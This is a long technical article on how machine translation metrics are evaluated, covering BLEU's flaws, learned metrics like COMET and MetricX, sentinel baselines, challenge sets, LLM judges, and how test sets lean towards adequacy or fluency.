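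For the 2019 results, Mathur and colleagues measured how far each system's human score was from the median, in units based on the typical distance, and removed systems more than 2.5 units away. They compared BLEU with metrics such as ESIM, a learned metric.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into German | All 22 | .97 | .99 |
| | 20, without outliers | .81 | .93 |
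| English into Kazakh | All 11 | .85 | .98 |
| | 9, without outliers | .58 | .90 |
| Gujarati into English | All 11 | .83 | .88 |
| | 10, without outliers | .97 | .99 |

For German, BLEU seemed nearly as good as ESIM until the outliers were removed. But removing outliers isn't always fair. For Gujarati, most metrics had scored the outlier too high, and leaving it out hides that mistake. Leaving out the edited entry in the Arabic test would hide the same kind of mistake, so a careful evaluator has to report results both with and without outliers.

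A developer usually wants to know which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also checked BLEU against human judgments on 1,362 pairs of systems. Papers at the time typically reported gains of one or two BLEU points, but people judged a difference of that size to be a real improvement only about half the time. When the BLEU difference was significant and between three and five points, people still found no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. When the BLEU difference was not significant, people preferred one of the systems in half of the pairs.

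Some of these errors may have come from the human judges. The human scores were WMT's slider ratings, and expert error marking of the following year's translations cast doubt on ratings of that kind. More than half of each metric's wrong decisions were shared by all five metrics in the comparison, which could mean that the metrics share a bias or that the human scores were wrong.

### References that sound translated

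BLEU can also be misleading when the reference is accurate. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) suspected in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that traces of the source language in human translations, such as its word order, favour systems that translate just as literally. They had linguists paraphrase WMT's English-to-German references as freely as possible while keeping the meaning.

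BLEU's rank correlation with the human scores of 22 systems from 2019 was .72 with the original references and .79 with the paraphrases. That means BLEU put roughly eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the right order when it used the paraphrases. For the 2018 systems, the correlation rose from .75 to .91. The paraphrases were more useful as references even though they had received lower marks for adequacy, at 81.8 out of 100 against 85.3 for the originals.

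The difference was clearest for three systems that Freitag and colleagues picked because BLEU was known to misjudge systems like them. The first learned only from existing translations. The second added a step that rewrites the output in more natural German. The third also learned from original German texts paired with machine translations of them, a method called back-translation.

| System | Human rating for adequacy | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
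|---|---|---|---|
| Existing translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting step | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the original reference, BLEU gave the highest score to the system that people liked least. The paraphrased reference reversed this, but the gaps were only 0.2 points, much smaller than the differences that Mathur and colleagues had found unreliable. The table is therefore better evidence that ordinary references penalise natural German than that paraphrases solve the problem.

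The matching phrases help explain the difference. For the top system of 2019, the four-token string that most often matched the original reference was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. The most frequent matches with the paraphrase were strings whose content a translator can hardly reword, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". With an ordinary reference, a system could get much of its score from stock phrases.

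Papineni and colleagues expected several references to balance out differences in style, but most evaluations since have used only one. Adding a second ordinary reference raised the correlation only from .72 to .75. Freitag and colleagues suggest that two translators working in the usual way share literal habits. Adding references cancels out only the habits that differ between translators.

### What the wrong metric may have cost

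*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), from Microsoft, reported the largest test. It used 2.3 million judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems, collected over almost three years in 232 translation directions. Paid bilingual annotators scored each translation against the source, without a reference. Across 3,344 pairs of systems, BLEU ranked the two systems in the same order as the annotators 74.6% of the time, where guessing would get about 50%. The metric chrF, which compares characters and so can give "speaks" most of the credit for matching "speak", reached 75.6%, and COMET reached 83.4%.

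Many of those pairs were nearly equal in quality. In the 1,717 pairs where people found a significant difference, BLEU's accuracy rose to 88.2% and COMET's to 96.5%. BLEU still scored the worse system higher in 203 of these pairs, by a median of 1.3 points. A researcher who treated a one-point gain as reliable would have chosen the worse system in many of these cases.

Kocmi and colleagues also asked whether BLEU had led Microsoft's developers to discard good systems. The developers had used BLEU to decide which new models to send to human judges, so the judges would rarely have seen a model whose translations read better but scored lower. If so, BLEU should look unusually accurate when a new Microsoft model is compared with the previous one, because people rarely judged the models it wrongly rejected. It should look less accurate when Microsoft's models are compared with other companies'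 systems, which nobody had filtered this way.

The figures fit this pattern. BLEU was the best metric on Microsoft's own models, at 99.4% to COMET's 98.1%, but on comparisons with outside systems it scored 90.7% to COMET's 98.4%. The first gap, however, is only two of the 161 pairs of Microsoft models. Kocmi and colleagues call the evidence indirect and offer another explanation, that models which pass a BLEU filter are easy for any metric to rank. To settle the question, someone would have to show the rejected models' translations to human judges.

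By then it was hard to get researchers to stop using BLEU. Kocmi and colleagues cite a survey by Marie and colleagues in which 98.8% of machine translation papers used it.

### What string matching is still good for

Callison-Burch and colleagues criticized BLEU but still considered it suitable for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways, where its errors are likely to affect both sides alike. This doesn't make it reliable for small differences, because two versions of one system may share the same faults and still be so close in quality that a one-point gain means little.

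BLEU also takes little compute, gives the same result every time and needs no training data, so it works in languages that learned metrics don't cover. *Nsanku* (2026), an evaluation of language models on Ghanaian languages, reports BLEU so that readers can compare the results with earlier work on African languages. It also reports chrF, which suits languages whose words take many forms. Kim and colleagues included chrF in their tests because researchers still use it widely to compare systems.

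*Nsanku* reports that BLEU came near the bottom when WMT tested metrics against expert ratings in 2022. BLEU did much better in 2025. Lavie and colleagues report that its soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems was .770 across the 14 language pairs with references, compared with .789 for chrF and .709 for COMET-22. The best result, .849, came from GPT-4.1, a language model that judged the translations without a reference. But chrF, BLEU and COMET-22 all did better than GPT-4.1 at scoring single segments.

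Most of the change seems to come from COMET. By ordinary pairwise accuracy, BLEU ordered 76.7% of pairs correctly at WMT, close to its 74.6% in Microsoft's data. COMET-22 ordered 70.1% correctly at WMT, far below the 83.4% for an earlier COMET in Microsoft's data. These figures are only roughly comparable because the languages and systems were different.

The organisers were surprised and could only suggest possible reasons. They had deliberately chosen difficult source texts, in segments as long as paragraphs, which left fewer segments to score. There were also more languages than before, and the translations varied more in quality. Learned metrics tend to do worse on languages and kinds of text they haven't been trained on, so these changes could hurt COMET more than BLEU. Part of the gap came from translation systems that developers had tuned to score well on metrics like COMET. With those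 systems excluded, the two metrics were almost equal, at .770 for COMET-22 and .769 for BLEU.

The organisers' method of calculation probably didn't distort BLEU's result much. Soft pairwise accuracy uses averages of segment scores, whereas BLEU is supposed to pool its matches over the whole test set. But BLEU's result was almost the same under ordinary pairwise accuracy, which doesn't need those averages.

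BLEU's success depended heavily on the references. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs. Judges had ranked the human reference above every system in five pairs, and around the middle in the other three (English into Russian, English into Chinese, and Czech into German). BLEU's accuracy was .151 lower in the second group, and COMET-22's was .043 lower. Eight language pairs are few, and those three could have been harder to rank. But several language models that judged without a reference were more accurate on those three than on the other five, by as much as .20. More likely, BLEU marked good translations down for differing from a mediocre reference.

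For its 2026 evaluation of metrics, WMT stopped commissioning references written from scratch. People now correct a machine's draft, or programs generate candidate references and select among them. A corrected draft will probably keep much of the system's wording, so a metric that counts shared words could favour that system over a better one that uses different wording.

### A failure to register meaning

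A metric that rewarded fluency more than adequacy would score "We do speak Italian" above "We not speak Italian", but BLEU normally scores them the same. If a program splits "don't", the first sentence scores higher, but only because "do" is part of "don't". BLEU also gives a very low score to the imaginary system that prints random passages of natural text, because the passages, however fluent, share few phrases with the references. In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, BLEU gave lower scores to the two systems that wrote more natural German.

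So BLEU's basic fault is that it measures resemblance to the wording of a reference translation, not that it prefers fluent prose, even if its errors favour one quality on average. Meaning and fluency raise the score only when they result in the same words in the same order as the reference, and a word that reverses the meaning lowers the score no more than a harmless synonym does.

The two faults would need different remedies. Developers could correct for excess credit to fluency by reducing the weight of longer matches. But no choice of weights can give the Italian candidates different scores, because they match the reference equally at every length. Counting only single words, for example, would give both .75. To rank A above B, a metric has to distinguish "not" and "don't", which are both negations, from "do".

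## Do learned metrics check the meaning or the style?

BLEU treats a missing "not" like any other missing word. A learned metric can do better because it compares sentences by more than their spelling. Whether it does depends on what it learned from the human ratings in its training data, and a metric can predict many of those ratings without comparing the translation with the source.

### How COMET produces a score

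Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced the best-known learned metric in *COMET* (2020). Its standard version works in three steps.

1. **Encoding.** A neural network called XLM-RoBERTa, which learned from text in about a hundred languages, converts the source, the output and the reference into three vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, even in different languages.
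2. **Combining.** COMET compares the output's vector *h* with the source's vector *s* and the reference's vector *r*, number by number. It multiplies the matching numbers and also takes the difference between them. It then joins the results to *h* and *r* in one longer vector: [*h*; *r*; *h* × *s*; *h* × *r*; |*h* − *s*|; |*h* − *r*|].
3. **Regression.** A smaller network turns this vector into a score. During training, both networks change so as to reduce the squared gap between the score and the human rating of the same translation.

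Suppose one number in the vectors tracked negation, and was .9 for the reference "We don't speak Italian", .8 for "We not speak Italian" and .1 for "We do speak Italian". The first translation would differ from the reference by .1 and the second by .8, and the network could learn that a large difference in this number goes with a low rating. Real vectors spread such information over many numbers, but this is how COMET could separate two sentences that BLEU scores the same.

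However, training doesn't guarantee that COMET learns this. It is trained only to match human ratings, so it will use whatever helps predict them. Because *h* also enters the combined vector by itself, the network can learn to reward outputs that read well, regardless of what the source says.

Rei and colleagues also built a version that learns from rankings. Its training data are pairs of translations of which people preferred one, *h*⁺, to the other, *h*⁻. Training moves the vectors until the better translation is closer to the source than the worse one is, by at least a set margin ε. The penalty for falling short is

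max(0, *d*(*s*, *h*⁺) − *d*(*s*, *h*⁻) + ε)

where *d* is the distance between two vectors, and a second penalty does the same for the reference. To score a new translation, this version takes the harmonic mean of its distances from the source and the reference and converts it to 1/(1 + mean). With distances of 3 and 1, the harmonic mean is 1.5 and the score is .40. The ranking version has no separate place for the output's own vector, so fluency can affect the score only by changing those distances.

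### Scoring without a reference

CometKiwi, a quality estimation model, feeds the source and the output into its network together, so it can compare their words directly. Lavie and colleagues report that the 2022 versions of COMET and CometKiwi were trained on the same ratings, which came mostly from WMT's sliders between 2017 and 2019. A metric that closely matches these ratings will also reproduce their mistakes.

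MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, instead of a purpose-built encoder. Its developers trained it first on slider ratings and then on a mixture of slider and MQM scores, with each example labeled by score type. They also made a version, MetricX-25-QE, that doesn't use a reference.

An LLM judge needs no training on ratings. GEMBA, an early example, prompts a GPT model for a quality score, and a later version prompts for a list of errors in the style of MQM. Kim and colleagues describe the newest version, GEMBA-v2, which scores each segment ten times and combines the results. At WMT in 2025 it used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, but agreed with people on single segments better than the full GPT-4.1 did with one plain prompt (.533 against .489). Repeated scoring may have helped by smoothing out random variation and producing finer distinctions than a single round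 number.

### How well can a metric do without the source?

A metric that checks meaning should fail without the source and the reference. Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) tried this kind of test in *Are We Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* and found that quality estimation models could do well on the standard datasets of the time without the source, or even without the translation. They concluded that such models might capture how fluent the output was and how complex the source was, but could not model adequacy effectively.

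A model can predict a translation's quality from the source sentence alone because some sentences are harder to translate than others. This difference in difficulty also explains the pooled correlation between accuracy and fluency. A model that has learned to recognise long, tangled sources can predict low scores for their translations and usually be right, but it can't rank two translations of the same source.

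Perrella and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a permanent check by training "sentinel" metrics without information that a good metric needs. One uses only the source, one only the reference and one only the output. If a sentinel ranks high in an evaluation of metrics, either the test is too easy or its measure of agreement is flawed.

Lavie and colleagues included two sentinels at WMT in 2025. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems, first for all systems and then without those that developers had probably tuned to score well on metrics. The last column gives accuracy at ordering translations of the same segment. All figures are averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

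| Metric | Texts used | All systems | Without tuned systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source, output | .849 | .840 | .489 |
| COMET-22 | Source, output, reference | .709 | .770 | .539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source, output | .681 | .747 | .524 |
| Output-only sentinel | Output | .572 | .684 | .494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Source, output | .526 | .551 | .484 |
| Source-only sentinel | Source | .509 | .495 | .193 |

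The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so its .509 is roughly what a metric would get for ranking systems without any information about their translations. CometKiwi-22 scored barely higher than that, and lower than the sentinel that never used the source. That sentinel also beat CometKiwi in the two language pairs without references, English into Italian and English into Maasai, where it scored .593 and CometKiwi scored .517.

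This doesn't mean that using the source made CometKiwi worse, because the two models have different encoders and the sentinel had newer training data, with ratings up to 2022. But CometKiwi was among the best reference-free metrics in 2022, and its good agreement with people then evidently didn't guarantee that it could compare a source with a translation in harder conditions.

An innocent explanation for the sentinel's success is that systems that convey meaning better usually write better too, so a metric that judges only the prose will often rank them correctly. The effect can be large. The output-only sentinel covered about a fifth of the .340 gap between the source-only sentinel's score and GPT-4.1's. With the tuned systems removed, it covered more than half of the gap.

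High agreement with human rankings can't by itself prove whether a metric checked the meaning. GPT-4.1 ranked systems far better than the sentinel metric, which sees only the output. The most obvious explanation is that GPT-4.1 compared the output with the source, though it may also be a better judge of prose.

### Why the output-only sentinel did well on segments

The output-only sentinel scored .494 on segments, slightly above GPT-4.1, even though comparing translations of a single segment should be a stricter test because it removes differences in difficulty between sources. This may be partly because WMT's segment-level measure counts only whether the metric orders two translations as people do (or ties them when people do), not how far apart they are. Suppose ten pairs of translations each differ by one awkward phrase, and an eleventh pair differs by a reversed meaning. A metric that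 detects only awkward phrases would still get ten of the eleven right.

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose an alternative to WMT's measure. For each pair of translations of the same source, they take the difference between the human scores and the difference between the metric's scores, then calculate one correlation over all these differences. A gap of five points therefore counts for more than a gap of one. On English-to-German data from 2024, the output-only sentinel came 6th of 26 metrics under WMT's measure and 16th under theirs.

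To find out why, DiIanni and Deutsch built artificial metrics that each detected one category of MQM error perfectly and no others. Under WMT's measure, a metric's success depended more on how many errors its category had (a rank correlation of .66) than on how severe they were (.30). Under the new measure, the correlations were .40 for number and .74 for severity. Fluency errors are numerous and mostly minor, so a metric that finds them scores well under WMT's measure. They also tested extra rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics, using data from 2023. For English into German, these rounds ranked first and second under the new measure, and fifth and eighth under WMT's.

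One extreme score can distort their measure. They also assumed from the start that a metric focused on accuracy should beat one focused on fluency, which others might dispute. But the human results give an independent reason to prefer their measure, if one accepts that a second expert should agree with the first more closely than a program does.

When DiIanni and Deutsch used a cruder measure, a single ordinary correlation over all segments, the source-only sentinel ranked 13th of 26 and the reference-only sentinel 15th. Both ranked above BLEU and chrF, even though each gives every translation of a sentence the same score.

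### Tests with planted errors

A more direct way to test whether a metric checks meaning is to give it a translation with a known error. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a challenge set, a test built to expose particular weaknesses. It pairs good translations with ones that contain an accuracy error. The errors fall into 68 types, from altered words to mistakes that require knowledge of the world to notice. A metric passes an item if it scores the good translation higher. After testing the metrics entered at WMT in 2022, Amrhein and colleagues advised developers to give more weight to the source and less to overlap with the reference.

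CoDrift, by Tan and colleagues (2025), tests for the weakness most likely in a metric that rewards fluency. Its translations begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text, as if "Non parliamo italiano" were translated as "We don't speak Italian, and the museum by the river opens at nine on weekdays." Tan and colleagues used language models to write several versions for each source, varying the length of the added text and how close it stayed to the topic. The set has 3,326 items in three language pairs.

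Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi, MetricX and another quality estimation model, ReMedy, often gave these translations high scores. The additions are grammatical, so a metric can detect them only by comparing the translation with the source. The high scores are therefore good evidence that these models don't reliably check whether every part of the output has a counterpart in the source. They don't show how often the problem affects the models' ordinary scores, because few real translations drift in this way.

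Another challenge set, SSA-MTE, uses real translations in 11 language pairs that involve African languages, with 12,768 human scores that rate only adequacy. For most metrics, the rank correlation with these scores was below .4, and for Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, it was around .1. MetricX-25 did about as well as chrF, which only matches characters. In languages with so little training data, a learned metric may not be able to compare meanings reliably.

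Some scoring errors have nothing to do with adequacy or fluency. The GAMBIT+ challenge set contains pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of a person with a particular job, where the source doesn't specify one. Both versions are equally faithful and grammatical, so they should get the same score. All ten metrics that its developers analysed gave the two versions significantly different scores. Most generally scored the masculine version higher, but often scored the feminine version higher for jobs like nursing and cleaning. The average gap was below 4% for some metrics and above 70% for two. One of those two, rankedCOMET, converts COMET's scores into ranks, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Even so, the pattern suggests that metrics partly base their scores on what is common in their training data.

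### Output in the wrong language

In the 2025 WMT evaluation, some systems also made serious errors that nobody had planted. Besides the Egyptian Arabic translations that came out in Modern Standard Arabic, some systems asked for Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, produced a mixture of languages, and some wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. An automatic filter chose which systems people would evaluate, and it let these systems through.

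Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if a human annotator scored it below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they then chose the cut-off that best separated these translations from the rest. This favours the metrics, since nobody knows the best cut-off in advance. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Judge | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 |
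| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 84 | 58 | 55 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| Output-only sentinel | 80 | 54 | 32 |
| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The Arabic scores are less impressive than they look, because when most translations are catastrophic, a judge can score well by flagging every translation. If 61% were catastrophic, for instance, such a judge would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 61%, which gives an F1 of 76%. The source-only sentinel, which never sees the translations, scored 76%, and no metric scored lower, so flagging everything would probably score about the same. Claude 4 scored 77%, which is hardly better. In the other two languages, Claude 4 did far better than the sentinels but still worse than a person.

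These translations fail because they ignore what the user asked for, so they are not evidence that metrics reward fluency over meaning. A Serbian sentence means the same in either alphabet, and Modern Standard Arabic can convey the source accurately. The input to a metric such as COMET includes the texts but not the request, and a judge that considers only whether the meaning survived will give such a translation a high score, even though an Egyptian reader who wanted everyday speech would not.

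For 2026 WMT dropped the automatic filter. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate every system entered.

### Metrics and judges in 2026

WMT also made its metrics test more like a human evaluator's work. According to WMT (2026), entrants had to predict people's contrastive ESA scores, and could use screenshots, videos and the instructions given to the translation systems. The planned baselines included four general-purpose language models and COMET-22, but neither CometKiwi nor a sentinel. Without a baseline that scores the output alone, it is harder to tell how much of a metric's agreement with people could come from judging the prose. The organisers presented their findings in October as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, so a good evaluator apparently no longer has to be one of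 the largest commercial models.

The entries took very different approaches. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for only a score, with no list of errors or justification, and sent it up to 20 segments at a time to save money. While developing the prompt, they discarded versions that were no better than CometKiwi and a related model, xCOMET, at separating flawed translations from good ones. The scores from such a judge don't show whether it compared the meanings.

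Other developers train their models on the judgements of language models. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, describe a translation model from the company Cohere that can also mark errors. In early experiments, training it on human annotations alone hardly improved on the baseline, perhaps because the annotators were inconsistent, so the researchers used errors marked by a strong language model instead. That gives the new model more consistent examples, but teaches it to miss any errors that the judge habitually misses.

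### Asking about accuracy and fluency separately

Asking a judge to score accuracy and fluency separately is one way to find out what it rewards. In an October 2026 study, Popov and colleagues had language models do this for 300 pairs of English-to-Russian translations, and checked how often the models chose the same translation as professional linguists did.

| Judge | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
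| One expert against the others | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| Merged reports of three models | 67.7% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-235B | 53.5% | 46.8% |

With 300 pairs, each figure has a standard error of nearly three points, so the top four judges are effectively tied. If the models judged mainly by style, they should match the experts on fluency and fall behind on accuracy. But the best ones did about as well as an expert on both, and the weaker ones did badly on both. This fits other evidence that recent metrics lean towards adequacy. A model could still get some of the accuracy choices right by picking the better-written translation. Running the same judges without the source would show how many.

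Results also depended on the prompt. When Popov and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash both translations at once, its agreement with the experts rose from 59.3% to 67.0% on accuracy and from 67.0% to 73.9% on fluency. An earlier model, GPT-5.2, was slightly worse at finding errors with two or more sample annotations from WMT's quick annotators than with none, but samples that several experts had agreed on made it better.

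Using separate prompts for meaning and form did not improve error detection. GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 48.7% to 44.6% when the researchers joined the two lists of errors, and to 45.5% when a model merged them. The joined lists contained slightly more of the serious errors but many more false alarms.

FACET, the judge by Kim and colleagues, goes further by withholding the source from its fluency prompt, because the researchers expected that showing it would lead the judge to report problems with meaning. Without the source, a mistranslation can't lower the fluency marks unless it also makes the text read badly. The accuracy prompt gives unsupported additions the highest severity on a scale from 1 to 4. The final score is zero minus the sum of all the error severities.

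Even so, FACET ranked human translations written from scratch far below post-edited ones. Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese each had both kinds of human translation, and in both pairs the post-edited version ranked first and the one from scratch ranked fifteenth, so the gap is not a result of comparing different languages.

FACET's separate prompts for fluency and accuracy can help show whether the judge was rewarding polish or penalising translators for departing from the source's structure. The fluency prompt doesn't include the source, so the judge can't penalise such departures there. If the translations from scratch lost most of their points under that prompt, the judge probably rated their prose as less polished. If they lost most of them under the accuracy prompt, it was probably marking free translations as wrong, as inexperienced human raters may have done with the paraphrased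 German reference in 2020.

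## Which way do metrics lean, and who decides what a good metric is?

FACET scores accuracy and fluency with separate prompts, but most metrics produce a single number, which doesn't show how much either quality contributed. To find out which quality a metric favours, *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of translation systems in which one was more adequate and the other more fluent. A single score can put only one of them first, so each ranking favours either adequacy or fluency. The results are the main evidence against the claim that metrics reward fluency over correctness.

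### Pairs where the two qualities disagree

Shayegh and colleagues used WMT's expert MQM annotations from 2023 and 2024. These cover English into German in both years, Chinese into English, English into Spanish, and Japanese into Chinese, with 12 to 17 systems in each set. They used Flamich and colleagues' lists to sort the marked errors into adequacy and fluency errors, then added up the penalties for each type. The two totals ranked 133 of the 463 pairs of systems in opposite orders, with the share ranging from 26% to 33% across the sets.

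For comparison, they included two measures that use only the translation. They trained one, FluencyX, to predict fluency penalties. The other was the perplexity of the text according to the language model Gemma 3. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the average probability:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(word | earlier words))

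If a language model gives the words of a sentence a geometric mean probability of 1/20, the sentence's perplexity is 20. Ordinary, predictable prose has low perplexity, so "We do speak Italian" should have a lower perplexity than "We not speak Italian".

| Measure | Disputed pairs: more adequate system ranked first | Other pairs: better system ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Human MQM total | 86% | 100% |
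| CometKiwi XXL | 78% | 92% |
| BLEU | 71% | 74% |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 90% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 perplexity | 38% | 81% |
| FluencyX | 22% | 84% |

A metric that ignored adequacy and measured fluency perfectly would score 0% in the middle column, and a coin toss would score 50%. All the widely used metrics score above 50%. CometKiwi XXL, a larger version of CometKiwi, ranked the more adequate system first almost four times in five. BLEU's 71% is less impressive, because BLEU also misranked a quarter of the easy pairs, those in which one system was better on both qualities.

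Every metric ranked the more adequate system first less often than the human total did. That could mean metrics give fluency more weight than the experts' penalties do, but random mistakes would have a similar effect. A metric that copied the human total and then reversed one pair in five at random would rank the more adequate system first about 72% of the time (.8 × 86% + .2 × 14%). Random mistakes explain MetricX-24's 64% less well, because it made few mistakes on the easy pairs, though the disputed pairs are probably harder.

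In a further test, Shayegh and colleagues compared individual translations instead of averaging over whole systems. They took translations of the same source that had equal fluency penalties but different adequacy penalties, and measured how much each metric's score changed per penalty point. They then did the same for translations with equal adequacy penalties but different fluency penalties. MetricX-24's score changed by .379 per point of adequacy and .257 per point of fluency. COMET-22's score also changed more with adequacy (.010 against .006), while perplexity changed almost three times as much with fluency as with adequacy.

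At these average rates, MetricX-24 would penalise "We do speak Italian" (5 points in MQM) by about 1.9 and "We not speak Italian" (1 point) by about 0.26. These rates are averages over many errors, so the metric might still miss the reversed meaning in the first sentence.

### How firm the result is

The averages hide large differences between test sets. MetricX-24 ranked the more adequate system first in 16 of 17 disputed pairs for English into German in 2023, but in only 16 of 38 for the same languages a year later. It did so in 11 of 23 pairs for English into Spanish. CometKiwi XXL varied less, from 65% to 94% of pairs. Each system also appears in many pairs, so one oddly rated system can shift a whole column of results.

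The 2023 German set is also doubtful. A later paper, *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026), left it out because annotators had labelled many of its errors "other" instead of assigning them to adequacy or fluency. Without that set, MetricX-24's average falls from 64% to 56%, and CometKiwi XXL's from 78% to 75%. So the evidence for an adequacy lean is fairly strong for CometKiwi XXL and weak for MetricX-24. Neither figure supports the claim that these metrics mainly reward fluency.

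How errors are labelled matters in the other sets too, since only the English-to-Spanish list counts wrong terms as accuracy errors. Five of the seven researchers on the 2025 study work at Google, which develops MetricX, though their results aren't especially favorable to it.

### The systems in the test set the standard

WMT tests a metric by comparing its ranking of systems with the ranking by total MQM penalty. That total is the sum of adequacy and fluency penalties, and its order mostly follows whichever of the two varies more from system to system. Three invented systems show why:

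| System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Y | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Z | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Lower is better, so the total ranks X first and Z last, which matches the adequacy order and reverses the fluency order. A metric that measured only adequacy would therefore get every pair right, and even a perfect measure of fluency would get every pair wrong. If the three systems had fluency penalties of 5, 3 and 1 instead, the totals would be 6, 5 and 4, and the perfect fluency measure would get every pair right.

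In the real data, the variance between systems averaged 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. Adequacy penalties alone put 96% of system pairs in the same order as the total penalty, while fluency penalties alone did so for 76%. The standard that metrics have to match is therefore mostly a ranking by adequacy.

Shayegh and colleagues attribute this to two biases. Intrinsic bias comes from the scoring scheme and the annotators, who penalise accuracy errors more heavily. Extrinsic bias comes from the choice of systems. If the systems being compared all produce fluent translations but differ in how often they get the meaning wrong, adequacy will decide the ranking whatever the penalties are.

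To separate differences between systems from the size of annotators' penalties, they used the DARPA evaluators' F-ratio, which divides the variation between systems by the variation within them. If annotators doubled every adequacy penalty, both kinds of variation would grow by the same factor and the ratio wouldn't change. A difference between the adequacy and fluency ratios should therefore reflect the systems and not the penalties. The ratio averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency.

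Some of that difference may come from the annotators after all. Almaghout and colleagues found that people agree less about grammar and style errors than about mistranslations. Inconsistent marking adds variation within each system, which lowers the ratio for fluency even if the systems differ a good deal in fluency.

### A test with a different mix of systems

Shayegh and colleagues then changed the mix of systems without collecting new ratings. For each source segment, they sorted the existing translations from most to least adequate. They assigned all the best ones to one imaginary system, all the second-best ones to another, and so on, so that the systems differed as much as possible in adequacy. They did the same for fluency and tested the metrics on the two sets together. Adequacy and fluency now disagreed on 49% to 71% of pairs.

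| Metric | Pairwise accuracy, real systems (rank of 13) | Pairwise accuracy, balanced test (rank of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | .889 (1st) | .805 (7th) |
| MetricX, retrained on MQM only | .862 (7th) | .833 (3rd) |
| AdequacyX | .881 (4th) | .847 (1st) |
| FluencyX | .697 (13th) | .676 (12th) |

CometKiwi XXL and the retrained MetricX swapped ranks, although neither metric had changed. Shayegh and colleagues attribute the swap to CometKiwi XXL's stronger lean towards adequacy, which the original test had favoured. The two also swapped ranks under soft pairwise accuracy.

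That explanation is probably incomplete. In the balanced test, the retrained MetricX was also more accurate on the pairs where adequacy and fluency agreed, at 90% to 87%, and a lean in either direction can't help there. AdequacyX, which Shayegh and colleagues had trained on adequacy errors alone, came first. It could win because they had balanced only the choice of systems and had deliberately kept the experts' penalties, so the more adequate system still had the better human total in 74% of disputed pairs.

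### Choosing the balance openly

Shayegh and Kazemi returned to the problem in September 2026 and gave up on removing the bias. An evaluator can't call a mix of systems biased without knowing what the right mix would be. WMT's entries are a small, filtered sample of the translation systems in use, and nobody knows how those systems differ as a whole. If they differ mostly in adequacy, a test dominated by adequacy represents them correctly, and "debiasing" it would make it worse.

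They propose that evaluators choose the balance and state it. They measure it with a number between 0 and 1:

β = adequacy variance / (adequacy variance + fluency variance)

When β is 0, the systems differ only in fluency, and when it is 1, they differ only in adequacy. The average variances from the 2025 study give a β of .36/(.36 + .12), or .75. This is only an illustration, because β is specific to each test set and varies widely. Among the 11 sets that Shayegh and Kazemi examined, β was lowest for English-to-German news in 2021, at .23, and highest for Japanese-to-Chinese in 2024, at .995. It was below .5 in three of the four sets from 2021 and at least .78 in all seven from 2022 to 2024. A metric that judged fluency well would therefore have had an advantage in much of the 2021 test and a disadvantage in the later ones.

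The method changes β by giving some systems more weight than others instead of inventing new ones. It finds the most nearly equal weights that reach the chosen balance. The effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, shows how much the unequal weighting shrinks the sample. Four systems with equal weights of .25 count as four. With weights of .4, .4, .1 and .1, they count as only about 2.9, so the result depends more heavily on two of them.

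The systems in a test set limit how far β can move. If no two systems differ much in fluency, no weighting of them can produce a test of fluency. For Japanese into Chinese, β can't go below .41, and even moderate changes in β leave few systems with much weight.

Checking that β works is difficult because nobody knows the true lean of a real metric. Shayegh and Kazemi therefore made altered versions of real metrics by adding known amounts of the human adequacy score and subtracting fluency, so they knew the versions' relative leans. As β rose, the test increasingly favoured the versions that leaned towards adequacy. But the same β can have a stronger effect in one test set than in another, so an evaluator can't just reuse a value from another test set. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest that the evaluator write a few pairs of translations, one slightly more adequate and the other slightly more fluent,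 and decide which is better for the purpose. The evaluator then adjusts β until the test favours metrics that make the same choices. A hospital and a publisher of novels might therefore end up with different settings and different metrics.

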